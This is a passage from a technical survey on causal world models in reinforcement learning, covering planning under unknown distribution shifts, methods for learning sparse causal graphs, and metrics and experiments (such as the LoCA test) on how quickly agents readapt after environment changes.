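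Richens and Everitt also explain why their result was not already known from transportability, an existing theory of what causal knowledge is needed to carry conclusions from one environment to another. That theory assumes that all prior knowledge takes the form of a causal graph. Neural networks can use other regularities, so assuming that agents use only causal knowledge would assume what the proof is meant to show. The new proof uses only the agent's policies and makes no assumption about how the agent arrived at them.

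### Planning when the shift is unknown

A causal model can help an agent find out which shift has occurred. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) shows how an agent that already has such a model can plan while uncertain about the shift. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a multi-step task in which the agent cannot see the full state, so it keeps a probability for each possible state, called a belief, and updates it after every observation. In a causal POMDP, the dynamics are a product of separate mechanisms, and each possible shift replaces some of them.

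The agent keeps a joint belief b(s, σ), the probability that the state is s and the shift is σ. After it takes action a and observes o′, its new belief is

b′(s′, σ) = [O(s′, o′) / P(o′ | a, b)] × Σ b(s, σ) × T1(v1 | parents; σ) × … × Tn(vn | parents; σ)

where the sum runs over the old states s, v1 to vn are the values of the variables in the new state s′, and the parents can include the action. O(s′, o′) is 1 if the observation fits the new state and 0 otherwise. The division by P(o′ | a, b) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In effect, the agent asks how well each combination of old state and shift would have predicted what it just saw.

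In a hypothetical version of KeyChest, the effect of a meal is partly random. Normal food restores the full amount of health with probability 0.9, and weakened food does so with probability 0.2. The agent initially assigns a 10% probability to the food having weakened. This rises to 47% after one meal that fails to restore the full amount, and to 88% after a second. The agent has updated its belief about which version of the health mechanism is in force without changing its world model.

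Suppose also that going to a distant chest is worth 10 if the food is normal and 0 if it has weakened, while staying near the food is worth 6 in either case. The distant chest is the better plan until the agent's belief that the food has weakened passes 40%, so the agent should change plans after the first disappointing meal. Each plan's value, graphed against this belief, is a straight line, and the agent chooses the plan whose line is highest at its current belief. The best achievable value is therefore made of straight pieces that bend upwards where they meet (it is piecewise linear and convex). More elaborate plans specify what to do after each possible observation, so they can include eating early to test the food.

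Many standard planning methods for POMDPs rely on this shape because it lets them store the value of every belief as a finite set of linear functions. In general, uncertainty about the dynamics can destroy the shape. Ceriscioli and Mohan proved that it remains for plans of any fixed length when the uncertainty is about which intervention has occurred, so the same methods still apply. Planning still takes a lot of computation. An agent with 1,000 possible states and 50 possible shifts, for example, has to track 50,000 combinations.

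The method also needs a correct causal model of the original environment and a list of possible shifts that includes the real one. An agent that has considered only weaker food and slower movement can explain a broken button only in those terms. The update assumes that the unknown shift stays the same, since σ is identical on both sides of the formula. If the food recovers after the agent has become almost certain that it is weak, the agent will need several good meals to change its belief, and it will interpret all the evidence from before and after the recovery as if one rule had produced it.

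## How does an agent learn a sparse causal graph of its environment?

A planner like Ceriscioli and Mohan's needs a causal model to start with. A programmer can draw one by hand for a small game, but an agent that receives only images has to find both the variables and the arrows between them. Volodin built CauseOccam to find both at once. Most other methods are given the variables and find only the arrows.

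### Finding features and arrows together

CauseOccam trains three neural networks together. An encoder turns each picture into a short list of numbers, called features. A world model takes the current features and the action, and predicts the next features, the reward and whether the episode ends. A third network rebuilds the picture from the features.

Every possible arrow in the world model has a probability. For each training example, the program uses these probabilities to draw a binary mask, with a 1 or a 0 for every arrow. When the world model predicts a feature, it multiplies each possible cause by the mask entry for its arrow, so it uses only the causes whose entry is 1.

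The 70 possible arrows can form about 10²¹ graphs, too many to try one by one. Gradient descent can instead gradually lower the sum of the arrows' probabilities, which is the expected number of arrows. To adjust one probability, the program compares the average error in examples with and without that arrow. No probability can fall below 1%, so each arrow appears in at least about 50 of the 5,000 examples in a batch, and an arrow that the program dropped too early can return.

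### The fewest arrows within a limit on error

CauseOccam minimises the expected number of arrows, subject to limits on three kinds of error:

minimise Σ pij
subject to E1 ≤ c1, E2 ≤ c2 and E3 ≤ c3

Here pij is the probability of the arrow from variable i to variable j. E1 is the error in predicting the next features. E2 is the third network's error in rebuilding the next picture from the predicted features, and E3 is the error in rebuilding the current picture from the current features. Volodin divides each difference by the quantity's standard deviation before squaring, so a model that always guesses the average has an error of 1. The user can then set a limit such as 0.03 without knowing the scale of the features.

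With only the limit on E1, the encoder could give every picture the same features, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. With only the limits on E2 and E3, the third network could do part of the prediction itself, and the graph would show the wrong causes. With only the limits on E1 and E3, the encoder could mix a variable into the features so faintly that the world model could ignore it.

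To solve the problem by gradient descent, Volodin combines everything into one quantity with a multiplier λ for each limit:

L = Σ pij + λ1(E1 − c1) + λ2(E2 − c2) + λ3(E3 − c3)

Training adjusts the networks and the probabilities to lower L. It also adds a small step size times (E − c) to each multiplier, without letting the multiplier go below zero. If the limit c is 0.03, the multiplier grows when the error E is 0.10 and shrinks once E is below 0.03.

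The multiplier λ determines how much an arrow must reduce the error to be kept. Suppose an arrow lowers one of the errors by Δ. Raising its probability by a small amount ε adds ε to the first term of L and takes λΔε off the error term, so the probability rises only if λΔ is greater than 1. The arrow must therefore lower the error by more than 0.001 when λ is 1,000, and by more than 0.01 when λ is 100. As a result, the program accepts almost any helpful arrow while its predictions are poor, and removes the weaker ones after it has met the limits. The alternative is a fixed penalty per arrow, but the user has to guess its size, and Volodin warns that a bad guess can ruin the result.

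The number of arrows does not measure the encoder's complexity. In principle, an encoder could number all the states of a game and output that number as its only feature. The graph would have just a few arrows, but the rule they represent would be as complicated as the whole game. Networks of limited size can't easily do this in a large environment, though Volodin shows that it is possible on a two-by-two grid.

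### A counter with five digits

The main test was a counter with five digits and five actions, each of which adds one to its own digit. The agent saw the digits as a picture with its pixels shuffled into a fixed random order, and received a reward for raising the lowest digit. Five digits and five actions can each affect five digits, the reward and the end of the episode, which makes 70 possible arrows. Volodin expected a graph with 24. Each digit would depend on itself and its action, the end of the episode on all five digits, and the reward on all five digits and four of the actions. (If none of those four happened, the fifth did.)

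After about 7.5 hours of training, CauseOccam found a correct graph with fewer arrows than that. Four features tracked four of the digits, and a fifth tracked the number of steps in the episode so far. Every action adds one to some digit, so the number of steps equals the sum of the digits, and subtracting the four tracked digits from it gives the missing one. The end of the episode depends only on the number of steps, so the graph needed one arrow to predict it instead of five.

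However, the graph with the fewest arrows does not always need the least relearning. Suppose one of the four tracked digits starts going up by two at a time. If each digit had its own feature, the rule for that digit would be wrong, and so would the rule for the end of the episode, because the total would no longer equal the number of steps. In the graph CauseOccam found, the rule for the total would also be wrong and would need a new arrow from the action.

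CauseOccam was less reliable elsewhere. In a system of five numbers with linear rules, it found the correct graph in about three minutes when it received the numbers directly. When a linear transformation mixed the numbers first, some runs ended with too many arrows. Volodin reports that runs either failed to meet the error limits or got stuck in local minima, where no small change improves the graph even though a better one exists. He also proves that the general problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that always finds the best graph. In KeyChest, his results cover only the player's position and health, and the result for health took six hours.

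Volodin suggested that an agent with such a model would need less data, could reuse parts of the model in other games, and might have to retrain only its encoder if an obstacle changed shape. He left these ideas to future work, and he did not test how quickly an agent recovered when its environment changed after training.

### Testing one arrow at a time

The search is easier if the variables are known. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Independent Causal State Abstraction*, also used random masks, but they took the variables from a robot simulator and added a fixed penalty for each arrow. A robot arm worked at a table with three cubes and three markers, and it could not interact with the markers. The sparse model was about as accurate as a dense one, which used every variable for every prediction, until the markers appeared where they had never been during training. With all three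 markers moved, the dense model's score (the logarithm of the probability density it gave to what happened) fell from 11.0 to 1.3, while the sparse model's fell from 10.7 to 10.2.

The price was hard to set. A high one removed arrows that matter only in rare events, and a low one left false arrows between things that often happen together. In *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022), the same group therefore gave each arrow its own test. The score for an arrow from variable i to variable j is

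CMI = average of log [ p(next j | action, all current variables) / p(next j | action, all current variables except i) ]

CMI is conditional mutual information. If variable i adds no information about the next value of j beyond that in the other variables and the action, the two probabilities are equal and the score is zero. The method keeps the arrow from i to j if the score reaches a threshold.

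A naive approach would need a separate network for every pair of variables. Wang and colleagues instead train one network for each variable j to predict it both from all the inputs and with one randomly chosen input removed, so the same network supplies both probabilities.

They present having no penalty to tune as an advantage, but they had to choose a different threshold for each environment, and rare events can still cause trouble. Suppose a KeyChest player reaches food on 2% of steps, and only the player's position predicts when. The arrow from position to health then scores about 0.10. If the player reaches food on 0.1% of steps, the arrow scores about 0.008, although it matters just as much to a starving player.

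The tests found better graphs than the fixed penalty did. In a simulated chemistry set with ten objects that change one another's colours, the tests classified at least 99% of the possible arrows correctly, compared with about 98% or more for the fixed penalty. For the robot's table, the figures were 90.2% and 84.4%. The graph for that table has 552 possible arrows, so even the tests misclassified about 54 of them.

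The finished graph also shows which variables an agent can ignore. Wang and colleagues keep every variable that the agent's actions can affect, directly or indirectly, and every variable that influences those. The planner can leave out a clock on the wall, which is neither. KeyChest's lamp has no effect on the reward, but it stays in because the player can switch it. This would be useful if the task changed so that the lamp affected the reward, whereas a model trimmed to fit the old reward would have lost it.

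*Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) continues this approach. It estimates the same score by comparing the actual next value with randomly drawn alternatives, and it can use one dynamics model for several tasks. As with its predecessors, someone has to supply the variables.

### What observation cannot settle

Wang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, recorded transitions are enough to identify the graph. The order in time settles the direction of each arrow. The assumptions are demanding, because the record has to include every relevant variable, no variable can affect another within the same step, and no variable can duplicate information in the others. For example, the position of a robot arm's hand follows from the angles of its joints. If the record contains both, removing either one doesn't change the predictions,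 so the test could reject both arrows, including the real one.

The false arrow from keys to health in KeyChest arose because the data included few cases of the player eating without a key. The food signal was noisy, so having a key was extra evidence that the player had reached food, and this improved the prediction of health. A test based on prediction could therefore accept the arrow, and more data of the same kind would only make it look more certain.

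Volodin and colleagues got around this by changing how the agent behaves. They fitted a linear model, dropped its small weights and picked one of the remaining arrows to test. If the model predicted that more of one variable leads to more of another, they rewarded the agent for maximizing the first and minimizing the second. If the arrow is real, this combination should be hard to reach. They then added the new data to the old, fitted the model again and repeated the procedure.

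They define the correct graph as the one whose predictions hold up best against the most damaging policy:

G\* = arg min over G of [ max over π of L(G, π) ]

where L(G, π) is the prediction error of graph G on data from policy π. One of their examples shows why ordinary data can favour a different graph. An agent can reach a reward through either of two rooms. One clue predicts the reward imperfectly in both rooms, and another predicts it perfectly in the near room but fails in the far one. To get to the far room, the agent has to choose the same action many times in a row, because a single wrong choice sends it back to the start. If this takes 20 choices, an agent acting at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Its data will favour the second clue, while the definition above favours the first.

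If some graph predicts the environment without error, an agent acting at random will eventually collect enough data to learn it, though perhaps not in a reasonable time. When predictions are imperfect, the agent needs to choose its interventions deliberately, because different policies can lead to different graphs however much data it collects.

Interventions also have limits. Volodin and colleagues describe an environment in which the first action leads to one of two states that look identical but have different outcomes. A model that uses only the latest observation can't tell the states apart, so it can at best predict how often each outcome occurs under the current policy, and that prediction changes with the policy. To distinguish the states, the agent would need to remember its first action. An agent can also intervene only on what its actions affect. A KeyChest player can use up a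 key but can't move the food, whereas Richens and Everitt's theorem relies on shifts to every variable.

### Is there a sparse graph to find?

All these methods assume that the environment has a sparse graph. *Dynamic Sparsity* (Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers had mostly checked this assumption in environments they designed themselves, such as a table with objects that cannot move. The paper instead examines eight common tasks from MuJoCo Playground, a collection of simulated robots that other researchers use as benchmarks.

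Pandaram and colleagues did not have to learn the graphs, because the simulator can calculate exact derivatives of its own dynamics. For every pair of variables, they calculated how much a tiny change in the current value of one alters the next value of the other, which gave them a table called the Jacobian. If an entry is zero in every possible state, there is no arrow between the two variables. A zero in a single state does not rule out an arrow, since a larger change might still have an effect. They trained an agent for each task, recorded a million steps and counted the entries that were zero throughout. They could not check every state, so their counts are upper bounds on the number of missing arrows.

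In four of the eight tasks, no entry was always zero. The other four had a few:

| Task | Entries between state variables | Always zero |
|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm reaching for a target | 16 | 3 (18.75%) |
| Six-link swimmer | 256 | 30 (11.72%) |
| Running cheetah | 324 | 17 (5.25%) |
| Running two-legged walker | 324 | 17 (5.25%) |

Every action affected every state variable in all eight tasks. Four of the tasks, including CartPole, had graphs with every possible arrow, although Volodin had expected CartPole's four variables and its actions to need only eight arrows in total.

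This is strong evidence against a strictly sparse graph, at least for these tasks and variables, but weaker evidence against a useful sparse approximation. Pandaram and colleagues counted any derivative above 10⁻¹² as an influence, while CauseOccam drops arrows that hardly improve its predictions. However, when Pandaram and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network on the same data and penalised it for large derivatives, its predictions got worse.

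Pandaram and colleagues found a different pattern when they looked at one moment at a time. In a task where a robot finger turns an object, many entries were zero on 85% of steps and others on 40%. About half of all entries were zero while the finger was away from the object, and none were zero while it was pushing. In another task, where a ball hangs from a cup on a string, far more entries were zero when the string was slack than when it was tight. These patterns usually lasted for several steps and then switched abruptly.

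### Two billiard balls

An environment can have a dense causal graph and still be simple at almost every moment. In a game with two billiard balls, the next velocity of each ball depends only on its own motion while they are apart, and on the motion of both when they touch. A single graph for the whole game has to include arrows in both directions between the balls, because a collision is always possible. With 15 balls, it needs 210 arrows from one ball to another, though at most moments none of them is active. The local causal graph contains only the active arrows, so it has none between the balls while they roll freely and two when a pair collides.

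A model that always uses all 15 balls can learn false connections, for instance if one ball was usually near the left cushion when another slowed down. Removing arrows from the single graph can't prevent this, because each arrow sometimes represents a real influence. Local graphs can also limit how much an agent has to relearn. If someone replaces a ball with a heavier one, predictions for collisions with it will be wrong, but the other balls will roll freely as before.

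An ordinary network doesn't learn a sparse causal graph by itself. The networks that Pandaram and colleagues trained had far fewer zero derivatives than the simulator, even when training included the correct derivatives. Later methods therefore make choosing the graph's arrows part of the model. SPARTAN, for example, selects a few influences at each step, and fine-grained causal dynamics learning groups situations and uses a separate graph for each group.

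To choose the arrows, however, the model has to detect whether two balls are touching, which requires the positions of both even when neither affects the other's motion. If it learned to recognise collisions from a misleading clue, such as the part of the table where they usually happened, it could switch on the wrong arrows after the balls had moved.

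## How is the speed of retraining measured?

Experiments can test whether a sparse causal model reduces how much an agent has to relearn, but the result may depend on how they measure speed. Which of two agents ranks as faster can change with the measure a researcher picks and when the measuring stops.

### Two agents after the same change

Suppose agents A and B each earned a reward of 100 per episode before their environment changed. A's reward then falls to 20, rises linearly to 90 over the next 50,000 steps and stays there. B's reward falls only to 60, rises to 80 over the same 50,000 steps and stays there. The best possible policy in the changed environment earns 90, which A reaches.

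Let J(k) be an agent's average return k steps after the change. The immediate drop is

D = J(before) − J(0)

which is 80 for A and 40 for B. It depends on how soon someone tests the agents. If the first test comes 5,000 steps after the change, both agents have already learned something, and the drops appear to be 73 and 38.

For a target return of c, the recovery time is

T(c) = the smallest k for which J(k) ≥ c

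B reaches 75 after 37,500 steps and A after about 39,300, but only A ever reaches 90. The two curves cross at 76, so B recovers first for any lower target and A for any higher one. Raising the target from 75 to 80 would therefore reverse the result.

The area under the post-change curve adds up the returns over a window of K steps:

AUC = J(0) + J(1) + … + J(K − 1)

Dividing the total return by K gives the mean return. B has the higher mean over the first 50,000 steps, and A has the higher mean over 200,000. A's total takes 125,000 steps after the change to catch up with B's, so B is the better agent for any job that ends sooner. The final level is the return at the end of the window and doesn't include earlier returns.

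Dynamic regret compares the agent with the best policy for the environment as it is at each moment. Run and Ding define it over T steps as

Regret = Σ [V\*t(st) − Vt(st)]

where V\*t(st) is the return that the best current policy can expect from the agent's state at step t, and Vt(st) is the return that the agent's own policy can expect. The definition works whether or not the agent updates its parameters. In the example, the mean regret is 90 minus the mean return.

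| Measure | A | B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate drop | 80 | 40 | B |
| Steps to reach 75 | 39,286 | 37,500 | B |
| Steps to reach 90 | 50,000 | never | A |
| Mean return over 50,000 steps | 55 | 70 | B |
| Mean return over 200,000 steps | 81.25 | 77.5 | A |
| Mean regret over 50,000 steps | 35 | 20 | B |
| Mean regret over 200,000 steps | 8.75 | 12.5 | A |
| Final level | 90 | 80 | A |

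Regret ranks A and B in the same order as the area does, because both agents face the same change. The advantage of regret is that zero has a clear meaning, but only if the comparison policy may change with the environment. Suppose an environment spends equal time under two rules. One action gives a reward of 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second, and the other action does the reverse. An agent that always takes the same action averages 0.5 per step, which is the most any fixed policy can earn, so its regret against the best fixed policy is zero even though it never adapts. Its dynamic regret, measured against a policy that switches actions when the rule changes, is 0.5 per step.

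In real agents, too, the size of the performance drop is a poor predictor of the recovery that follows. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), a benchmark with 20 models and 18 environments, found different recoveries after similar drops, though the groups it compared contained different environments.

A later drop may also be smaller for reasons unrelated to learning. In environments with three changes, the benchmark's mean score over the first four affected tasks was 68.62 after the first change, 70.50 after the second and 72.53 after the third. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* does not conclude from this rise that agents got better at recovering, because the tasks and the changes were different each time.

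To compare results across environments, it helps to know how much each environment changed. Run and Ding give a formula for this, the variation budget:

B = Σ ( ‖Pt − Pt−1‖∞ + ‖Rt − Rt−1‖∞ )

Here Pt stands for the dynamics at step t and Rt for the rewards, and each term is the size of the largest change. The budget is a poor measure of how much an agent has to relearn. If opening a chest in KeyChest gave a reward of 10 and now gives nothing, the budget is 10 and the player should stop opening chests. If it now gives 20, the budget is also 10, but the player can mostly carry on as before. The budget would still be 10 if every reward in the game had changed by 10, so it also doesn't measure how many mechanisms changed, and the case for sparse models depends on that number.

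Wibowo and colleagues combine several measures into a single shift adaptation score. With returns rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it is

SAS = √(Zfinal × Zend) / [1 + (Trec / Hpost) × (1 − Δrec) × (1 − Zend)]

Zfinal summarises performance before and after the change, Zend is the final level, Trec is the recovery time and Hpost is the length of the window. Δrec, the recovery gain, is the rise from the lowest point to the final level. For a target of 75 and a window of 200,000 steps, the denominator is about 1.006 for A and 1.03 for B, so recovery time hardly affects either score. The gain also favours agents whose performance falls a long way, such as A, because they have more to recover. The numerator can offset this, but a reader who sees only the combined score can't tell which part produced it.

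### When has an agent recovered?

A single good test can be luck. Run and Ding therefore average over w consecutive measurements and set the target as a share α of the best possible return:

Trec = the smallest k for which the mean of J(k), …, J(k + w − 1) is at least α times the mean of J\*(k), …, J\*(k + w − 1)

where J\* is the return of the best policy for the current environment. Ignoring the averaging, an α of 0.8 sets the target for A and B at 72, which B reaches after 30,000 steps and A after about 37,100. An α of 0.9 sets it at 81, which A reaches after about 43,600 steps and B never reaches.

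*Tracking Drift* (2026), a paper on adjusting how randomly an agent acts as its environment changes, instead counts the steps until the return is back at its old level. By this standard, neither A nor B ever recovers. If the change had made the environment easier, so that the best policy earned 150, an agent could be back at 100 almost immediately and still have most of its relearning to do. *Tracking Drift* also divides recovery time by the total length of training, so a 20,000-step recovery counts as 0.02 in a run of one million steps and 0.01 in a run of two million.

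Recovery time alone can make an agent look successful even if its performance later declines. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) describes two agents that came close to the best possible return after the reward changed, then got worse as training continued and useful old experience dropped out of their replay buffers.

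*SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026), which tests poker agents against opponents that change their style, uses a stricter rule. An agent has recovered only when its running result has stayed above a reference value for a set number of consecutive hands. In the paper's bait-and-switch test, the SafeAdapt agent took 11.9 hands to recover, compared with 22.5 and 41.7 for two alternatives, and had the lowest regret.

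Some runs do not recover before the session ends. *SafeAdapt-Poker* treats these as right-censored, meaning their recovery time is known only to be longer than the session. Leaving them out would make recovery look faster than it is. If eight runs recover in 20,000 steps and two have not recovered after 200,000, the average over the successful runs is 20,000, the same as for an agent that recovers in 20,000 steps every time.

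### The Local Change Adaptation test

All of these measures mix several abilities. An agent may recover quickly because it explores well or updates its parameters aggressively, even if it has no world model. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test to isolate one ability that a world model should provide, which is using knowledge of a change in one place to work out what to do differently everywhere else.

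An episode can end at two places, T1 and T2, on opposite sides of the environment. At first, reaching T1 gives a reward of 4, reaching T2 gives a reward of 2, and nothing else gives any reward. The agent trains across the whole environment until it stops improving, and by then it heads for T1 from most starting points.

The reward at T1 then falls to 1. For a while the agent starts every episode close to T1, behind a one-way passage, and cannot get back out. It can discover the new reward but cannot observe the rest of the environment. T2 is now the better destination from almost everywhere outside this area, although nothing there has changed.

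Finally, the agent trains with access to the whole environment again, and the scoring begins. At regular intervals, the experimenters pause learning, start the agent roughly midway between T1 and T2, and record the share of episodes in which it reaches T2 within a time limit. The LoCA regret is

LoCA regret = Σ (1 − fi) × Δ

where fi is that share in test i and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. If the tests are 1,000 steps apart and the agent scores 0, then 0.5, then 1 from then on, its regret is 1,500 steps.

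A LoCA regret of zero means that the agent goes to T2 every time from the first test. To do this, it must already have changed its behaviour in places it had not revisited, by combining the new reward with what it remembered about the rest of the environment. A slow learner can also have zero LoCA regret, because scoring starts only after the agent has had time to learn. In a small grid world, van Seijen and colleagues slowed a planning agent's learning to a tenth of its normal rate. Its regret when learning the new task from scratch rose from about 7,300 steps to 78,800, but its LoCA regret was zero at both speeds.

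The grid world also shows that fast learning from scratch can go with slow adaptation. Three agents had models that predicted one, two or five steps ahead:

| Model predicts | Regret from scratch (steps) | LoCA regret (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| Two steps ahead | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| Five steps ahead | 34,510 | 34,770 |

Of the three models, the five-step model did best when training from scratch but worst after the change. It predicted where the agent would be after five steps of its usual behaviour, so the agent's old habit of going to T1 was part of the model.

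van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model and had achieved the best results of its time on Atari games. The task was a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. T1 was at the top of the hill, and the car reached T2 by nearly stopping at the bottom. MuZero's best LoCA regret was about 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), a standard method without a world model. This was a clear improvement, but well short of zero on a simple task. PlaNet, another agent with a learned model, never solved the task, so it received no score.

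### From a score to a verdict

Two years later, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) criticised the metric in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. The regret depends on the time limit and on where the test episodes start. When outcomes are random, even a perfect agent sometimes ends up at T1, so its regret may not be zero.

Their most serious objection is that the size of a regret above zero is a poor measure of the world model. Once the agent can visit the whole environment again, almost any learning method can adapt, and better exploration or a better representation of the state will speed up adaptation. By this argument, MuZero's result shows that it failed to adapt from local experience, but not how close it came to doing so.

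Wan and colleagues kept the two tasks and the one-way passage but changed the scoring. They start test episodes anywhere in the environment and compare the agent's average return with that of the best policy for the current task. An agent is adaptive if it gets close to the best return both before the change and afterwards, while it is still confined near T1. It is non-adaptive if it does so only before the change. If it never learned the original task, the test is inconclusive. The last stage of training is now optional, but it can show that an agent could not learn the new task under any conditions.

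The revised test is more reliable but no longer measures speed. An agent passes if it eventually adapts, and only its learning curve shows how long that took.

Their grid-world results show why a comparison with the best policy matters. Three agents with world models learned the original task about equally well, but only one adapted. The other two mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. Sarsa(λ) did not adapt either, but it kept going to T1 and collecting the reward of 1, so its average return was higher than theirs.

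Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn world models from images, on a simulated arm that reaches for one of two targets. Both failed, whether they kept their old experience after the change or cleared it. A simpler agent with a linear model, adaptive linear Dyna, passed on Mountain Car, but a version with neural networks did not.

Later changes to the agents fixed some of these failures. PlaNet and DreamerV2 passed when Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed which old experience the agents discarded from their replay buffers. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) gave agents separate models, or separate parts of one model, for different regions of the environment. These versions of PlaNet and Dreamer also passed, and adapted much faster than the agents with altered replay buffers.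 The same ranking held in two harder versions of the test, one with noisy rewards and one that also made the area around T1 slippery.

These results are evidence about particular designs, not about current agents in general. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) still uses the 2022 failures to argue that an agent with a world model cannot necessarily revise it selectively. It also points out that the test covers one narrow change of reward and restarts the agent after every episode, so passing it does not show that an agent can keep learning more broadly. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues make a similar point when they call LoCA an analytical tool rather than a benchmark.

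### Choices that change the ranking

Retraining takes computation as well as experience. A reaches a return of 80 after about 42,900 environment steps, while B needs 50,000. But if A updates its networks ten times per step and B only once, A needs about 429,000 updates to B's 50,000. Environment steps matter most for a robot that wears out, while updates and wall-clock time matter more in a fast simulator. Alver and colleagues report both experience and computation. Their simplest design took three times as much memory and wall-clock time as an ordinary agent, so they also built a version that took about the same.

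Retraining time can be counted from when the environment changes or from when the agent notices the change. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) describes an agent that monitors its own prediction errors to detect a change before it discards old experience. Suppose such an agent needs 8,000 steps to notice a change and 12,000 more to relearn, while another starts adapting immediately and takes 15,000. The agent with the detector is faster only if counting starts at detection. LoCA doesn't signal the change to agents, but Wan and colleagues in effect signaled it to some of them by clearing their replay buffers at the right moment. Run and Ding recommend reporting the detection delay separately, along with missed changes and false alarms.

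An easily forgotten alternative to retraining is to train a new agent from scratch. In the grid world, the five-step model needed as much training after the change as it had needed from scratch, so its earlier experience saved no training. This comparison is fair only if the new agent starts from reasonable initial values. Van Seijen and colleagues note that these values affect the regret when training from scratch but not the LoCA regret, because the first stage of training removes their influence.

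Small differences may also disappear when researchers repeat an experiment with more seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices. MuZero's two best settings had LoCA regrets of 2,240 and 2,460 steps, with standard errors of about 400 each, so their order could easily be due to chance. The gap between them and Sarsa(λ) was much larger than the errors. Run and Ding also ask for variation in the changes themselves, including their order and frequency. Twenty runs with the same change show how reliably an agent copes with that change, but not whether it would cope with another.

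Finally, a ranking may depend on whether the evaluation retests the old task. LoCA scores agents only on the current task, and an agent has to forget the old reward at T1 to pass. This scoring is reasonable if the change is permanent. But if KeyChest's food weakens every winter and recovers every spring, an agent that overwrites its old health mechanism may adapt perfectly each time and still have to relearn the same two rules every year. Run and Ding therefore list recovery time after a return to earlier conditions as a separate measure.

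## Do agents with sparse causal models recover faster in experiments?

In most of the experiments below, systems with sparse causal structure needed less new data after a change than the denser systems used for comparison. But the sparse systems usually had other advantages, such as fewer parameters to update, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from sparsity.

### A fixed graph and a few parameters for each change

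Biwei Huang and colleagues introduced an early design, AdaRL, in 2021. It learns one causal graph for all environments, plus a short list of change parameters for each environment. These parameters are extra causes in the graph, with arrows only to the mechanisms that vary. The policy receives them as input along with the state. In a new environment, the agent estimates them from a small sample and keeps its old policy. In KeyChest, the policy could use one parameter for the strength of food to set how often the agent eats, provided the agent had trained with food of several strengths.

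Yang and colleagues later used AdaRL as a baseline for their own system. On CartPole with a different cart mass and gravity, AdaRL scored 468 out of 500 and needed 4,000 steps of new data. Dreamer, an agent with a dense world model, scored 398, which Yang and colleagues counted as a failure to adapt. AdaRL did no better than Dreamer on five Atari games, where the tasks differed in mode and difficulty. Its average score was lower than Dreamer's in four games, though these differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

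Variational Causal Dynamics (VCD), from 2022, replaces whole mechanisms instead of adjusting a few parameters. Lei and colleagues give each variable its own small network, which receives only that variable's causes. All environments share one graph and one set of standard mechanisms. For each environment k, the model also learns a switch Rki for every variable i:

P(next state in k) = product over i of (standard mechanism i)^(1 − Rki) × (new mechanism i for k)^Rki

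The model uses the new mechanism when the switch is 1 and the standard one when it is 0. In KeyChest with weaker food, only the switch for health would be 1.

After a change, VCD keeps its graph and its standard mechanisms. It learns the switches and the new mechanisms together, with a small penalty for each switch that is on. The penalty makes it reuse an old mechanism unless replacing it clearly improves the predictions.

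Lei and colleagues tested VCD on a simulation of four particles that pull and push on one another. The state has eight coordinates, two for each particle. They trained VCD on 2,000 trajectories from each of six versions of the simulation. They then gave the model datasets of various sizes from a seventh version, in which one particle could move only horizontally.

The experiments compared VCD with two forms of RSSM, the dense world model used in PlaNet. One was a single model trained on all six versions of the environment, which continued training from its existing parameters on a new version. The other used a separate model for each version and trained a new one from random parameters.

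When VCD observed mixtures of the coordinates, it needed only a single trajectory to turn on the correct switch and no others. It predicted the particles' motion much more accurately than the two dense models, which overfitted the small datasets. All the models improved with more data, and VCD's advantage was clearest when data was scarce. This agrees with the simulations by Bengio and colleagues, in which the causal model learned faster but the other model eventually caught up.

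VCD also did better than the dense models on scarce data when several mechanisms changed at once. Lei and colleagues tested this by strengthening a spring between two particles, which altered four of the eight mechanisms because the spring acts on both coordinates of both particles. VCD had this advantage even though its graph missed seven of the 26 true arrows and added eight false ones. The missing arrows all represented weak influences on one type of force.

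### Adapting by fitting one token

A fixed graph is adequate for four particles that always affect one another, but less useful for balls that interact only when they collide. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) therefore lets the graph change at every step.

SPARTAN is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. It represents each object by a token, which is a list of numbers, and passes information between tokens in each layer. An ordinary Transformer gives every connection between tokens some weight, but SPARTAN uses hard attention, which means that each connection is either open or blocked. For each connection, it randomly draws a 1 (open) or a 0 (blocked), with a probability that depends on the current state of the two objects.

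Blocking a direct connection is not enough when the network has several layers. Suppose ball A can pass information to ball B in the first layer, and B can pass it to ball C in the second. A then affects the prediction for C, although neither layer connects them directly. SPARTAN counts all such routes with the matrix

Ā = (AL + I) … (A2 + I)(A1 + I)

where A1 to AL are the tables of ones and zeros for the L layers, and I stands for each token's connection to itself. The entry of Ā for C and A is the number of routes from A to C. The local causal graph has an arrow wherever this number is at least 1.

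Training minimises the expected total of Ā while keeping prediction error no higher than that of a fully connected version of the same model. SPARTAN should therefore drop connections only if its predictions don't get worse. It enforces this limit on error with a multiplier, much as CauseOccam does.

SPARTAN represents each changed environment with an extra token. Each training example is labelled with its environment but not with the objects that the change affects. SPARTAN has to learn which objects these are by opening connections to them from the environment's token, and these connections count towards the total in Ā. In a new environment, SPARTAN fits a new token by gradient descent and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

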